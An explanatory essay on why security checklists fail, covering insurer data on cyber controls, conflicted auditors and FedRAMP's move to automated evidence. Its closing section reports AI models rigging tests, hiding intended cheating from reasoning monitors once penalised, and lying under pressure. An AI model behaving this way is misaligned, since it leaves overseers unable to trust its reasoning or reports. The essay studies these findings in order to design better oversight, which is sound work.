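|---|---|
| Hardening, such as turning off services nobody needs | 5.58 |
| Strict management of powerful accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

The last row is surprising because multi-factor authentication had the weakest link with claims of the 11 controls Marsh McLennan tested, although Microsoft had found that it cut the risk of account takeover by 99%. Uneven adoption may explain part of the difference. A company with 1,000 staff can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication when 950 of them have it, but an attacker needs only one of the other 50 accounts. Marsh McLennan's clients may also have faced more capable attackers, who can get around multi-factor authentication.

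Patching speed was the second most reliable predictor across the studies, after the number of ways into a company's network. Among the insurer Coalition's customers, those with one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supported were more than three times as likely.

Selection bias is a problem here too. In one study, companies with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack, although multi-factor authentication doesn't help a company restore its files. Those companies were probably better at security in general. Marsh McLennan also tested each control separately, so some of the apparent effect of hardening may come from other things that careful companies do. Woods and Seymour both worked for Coalition, an insurer whose data were part of the review, but their main recommendations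 were patching and careful configuration, which an insurer can't easily sell.

Woods and Seymour conclude that how well a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that rules requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion has good support. Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* describes a similar finding from Marsh McLennan in 2025, that monitoring software on individual devices seemed to work best when a company had installed it on a high percentage of them. But the second conclusion goes too far. The importance of implementation is a good argument against asking "Do you install security updates?" but a much weaker one against asking how many days a company took to install the last 20 critical updates. In another of the studies, organisations that adopted six simple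 controls cut their chance of suffering an attack from 80% to 42%.

Practice matters as well as equipment. Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, according to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges key cybersecurity control reducing cyber risk*. Target had the equipment, but its staff didn't respond to the alerts.

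### Documents that replace results

These cases suggest how a checklist that started out useful can turn into paperwork. An assessor can't watch every server, so they ask for documents. The organisation learns which documents pass, its staff spend their time improving them, and nobody notices when the systems no longer match what the documents describe.

The US State Department spent $133 million over six years on about 95,000 pages of security documents for some 150 systems, its information security chief, John Streufert, told Congress in 2010. The department then began scoring its computers from frequent automated scans and showing managers their results. Measured risk on its main unclassified network fell by about 90% in a year. The scores covered Windows computers but not equipment such as routers, so overall risk probably fell by less.

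The remedy is to test the system as well as read about it, as Cyber Essentials Plus does. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, already had the basic certificate when it moved up to Plus, and its IT manager told Pye Tait that the outside assessment had found things that "weren't quite right". Asking for quantities also helps. OPM could say yes when asked whether it ran regular scans, but asking what percentage of servers the last scan had covered would have exposed the gap if someone had checked the answer against a complete list of servers, which OPM didn't have.

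A frontier developer's document might describe a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. An assessor learns much more by sending the filter 300 such requests than by reading the description.

### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Shops hire and pay the assessors who certify them against the payment card security standard. Organisations likewise pay for Cyber Essentials certificates and can choose among 380 certification bodies. An assessor who fails too many customers may lose business to a more lenient one.

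Only 1.1% of Cyber Essentials applicants fail. Assessors could be lenient, or applicants could be fixing their problems first. Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts, had a mock assessment before it applied, which showed it where to improve. If most applicants do the same, the low failure rate is a success. Publishing what applicants fixed would help distinguish the two explanations.

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers changed three things:

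- They assigned each auditor at random instead of letting the factory choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also began to pollute less. The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

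A security checklist could copy all three features of the Gujarat rules. Cyber Essentials already has a fixed price for its basic certificate, but applicants pay it themselves. Under Illinois's audit law for frontier developers, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Repeat measurements may be the easiest feature to add, since a state could hire a second evaluator to rerun a small random sample of the first evaluator's tests.

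### FedRAMP and the problem of one date standing for a year

Intruders entered Target's network about two months after the company was certified. An annual assessment can be accurate on the day and still be a poor guide to the rest of the year. A company could turn off a protection in November, turn it back on the following August and pass its assessment each September.

Unannounced checks make it riskier to leave a protection off. If it is off for ten months of the year, one check on a random day has an 83% chance of catching the lapse. Short lapses are much harder to catch. If the protection is off 10% of the time, four random checks have only about a 34% chance of finding it off.

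Automated checks can run every day, and the US government has been moving its approval process for cloud services in this direction. The process, FedRAMP, dates from 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. In its traditional form, it works like this:

1. A company writes a security plan that explains how its service meets each relevant control in NIST's catalogue. A service of moderate sensitivity has 323 controls to meet.
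2. An accredited assessor, which the company usually hires and pays, tests the controls and writes a report.
3. A federal agency reviews the material and decides whether to accept the risk.
4. Other agencies can reuse the same material instead of starting again.
5. The company submits vulnerability scans every month, and an assessor returns every year.

Monthly scans already supplemented FedRAMP's annual assessment, but most of the evidence was still long written descriptions. In March 2025, the programme announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Companies now show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", where possible with machine-readable evidence that their systems produce automatically. For example, a company could run a program every day that counts the accounts without multi-factor authentication, instead of writing a paragraph about it.

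FedRAMP tried this on low-sensitivity services in 2025 and late that year started a pilot for moderate-sensitivity ones, which ran into 2026. It planned to open both levels to companies generally during 2026 and deal with the most sensitive services later, while the older process continued for the time being. Separately, a 2024 White House memo gave agencies until July 2026 to have tools that could read and produce machine-readable evidence.

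Automated checking deals well with outdated evidence, and partly with documents that don't match the system. It doesn't change who pays the assessor, and it works best for facts that a program can look up. At Target, a daily check would have confirmed that the detection software was running, even as staff missed its alerts. A frontier developer could use automated checks to prove that its filters were on and that nobody had changed the model since the last safety test. Finding out whether the filters stop a skilled attacker would still require people or software to try to get past them.

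### Measures that become targets

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. For example, attackers ever exploit only about 5% of known software vulnerabilities, so a company with 1,000 of them could fix the 950 that attackers ignore, leave the other 50, and report that it had fixed 95%. CISA's catalogue helps companies focus on the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

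Attackers also learn which standards companies are trying to meet. Canopius' *Using Threat Intelligence to Assess the Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls* argues that insurers' minimum standards now protect less, partly because they have become easy to predict. Canopius, itself an insurer, would tailor standards to each customer. That would make them less predictable but also harder to compare, and a company could more easily negotiate a weak one. A common minimum with some tests that change each year seems a better compromise.

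AI training makes this problem worse because it selects for whatever raises a score. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether the model is about to take a shortcut, such as rigging a test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model when its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. The model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

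An accidental penalty on what a model wrote in its reasoning made that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have made the model seem much more honest. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

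*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes an earlier, deliberate experiment at OpenAI that showed the same effect. When researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating. The two cases support a rule that developers should keep at least one measure of bad behaviour out of training and use it only to check the result. A criterion could require this, and an auditor with access to the training records could verify it.

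A safety score can also improve without anyone trying to improve it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's capability. It gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on ordinary benchmarks, then compared those scores with the models' safety scores. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A correlation of 0.8, for example, would mean that capability accounts for 64% of the variation in safety scores. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and report that safety had improved.

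More capable models didn't score better on every safety benchmark. They weren't reliably better at resisting jailbreaks, and they knew more that could help someone make a weapon. Ren and colleagues recommended that developers of safety benchmarks report how closely scores track capability.

Some of the same researchers followed this in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. They count the model as lying if it contradicts its own belief, but not if it sincerely repeats a mistake. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. On an ordinary test of truthfulness, their greater accuracy could have been mistaken for greater honesty.

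Newer tests still need this kind of check. Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example, may partly reflect how capable each model is. Evaluators could check this by comparing two models only on tasks that both have shown they can complete without cheating.
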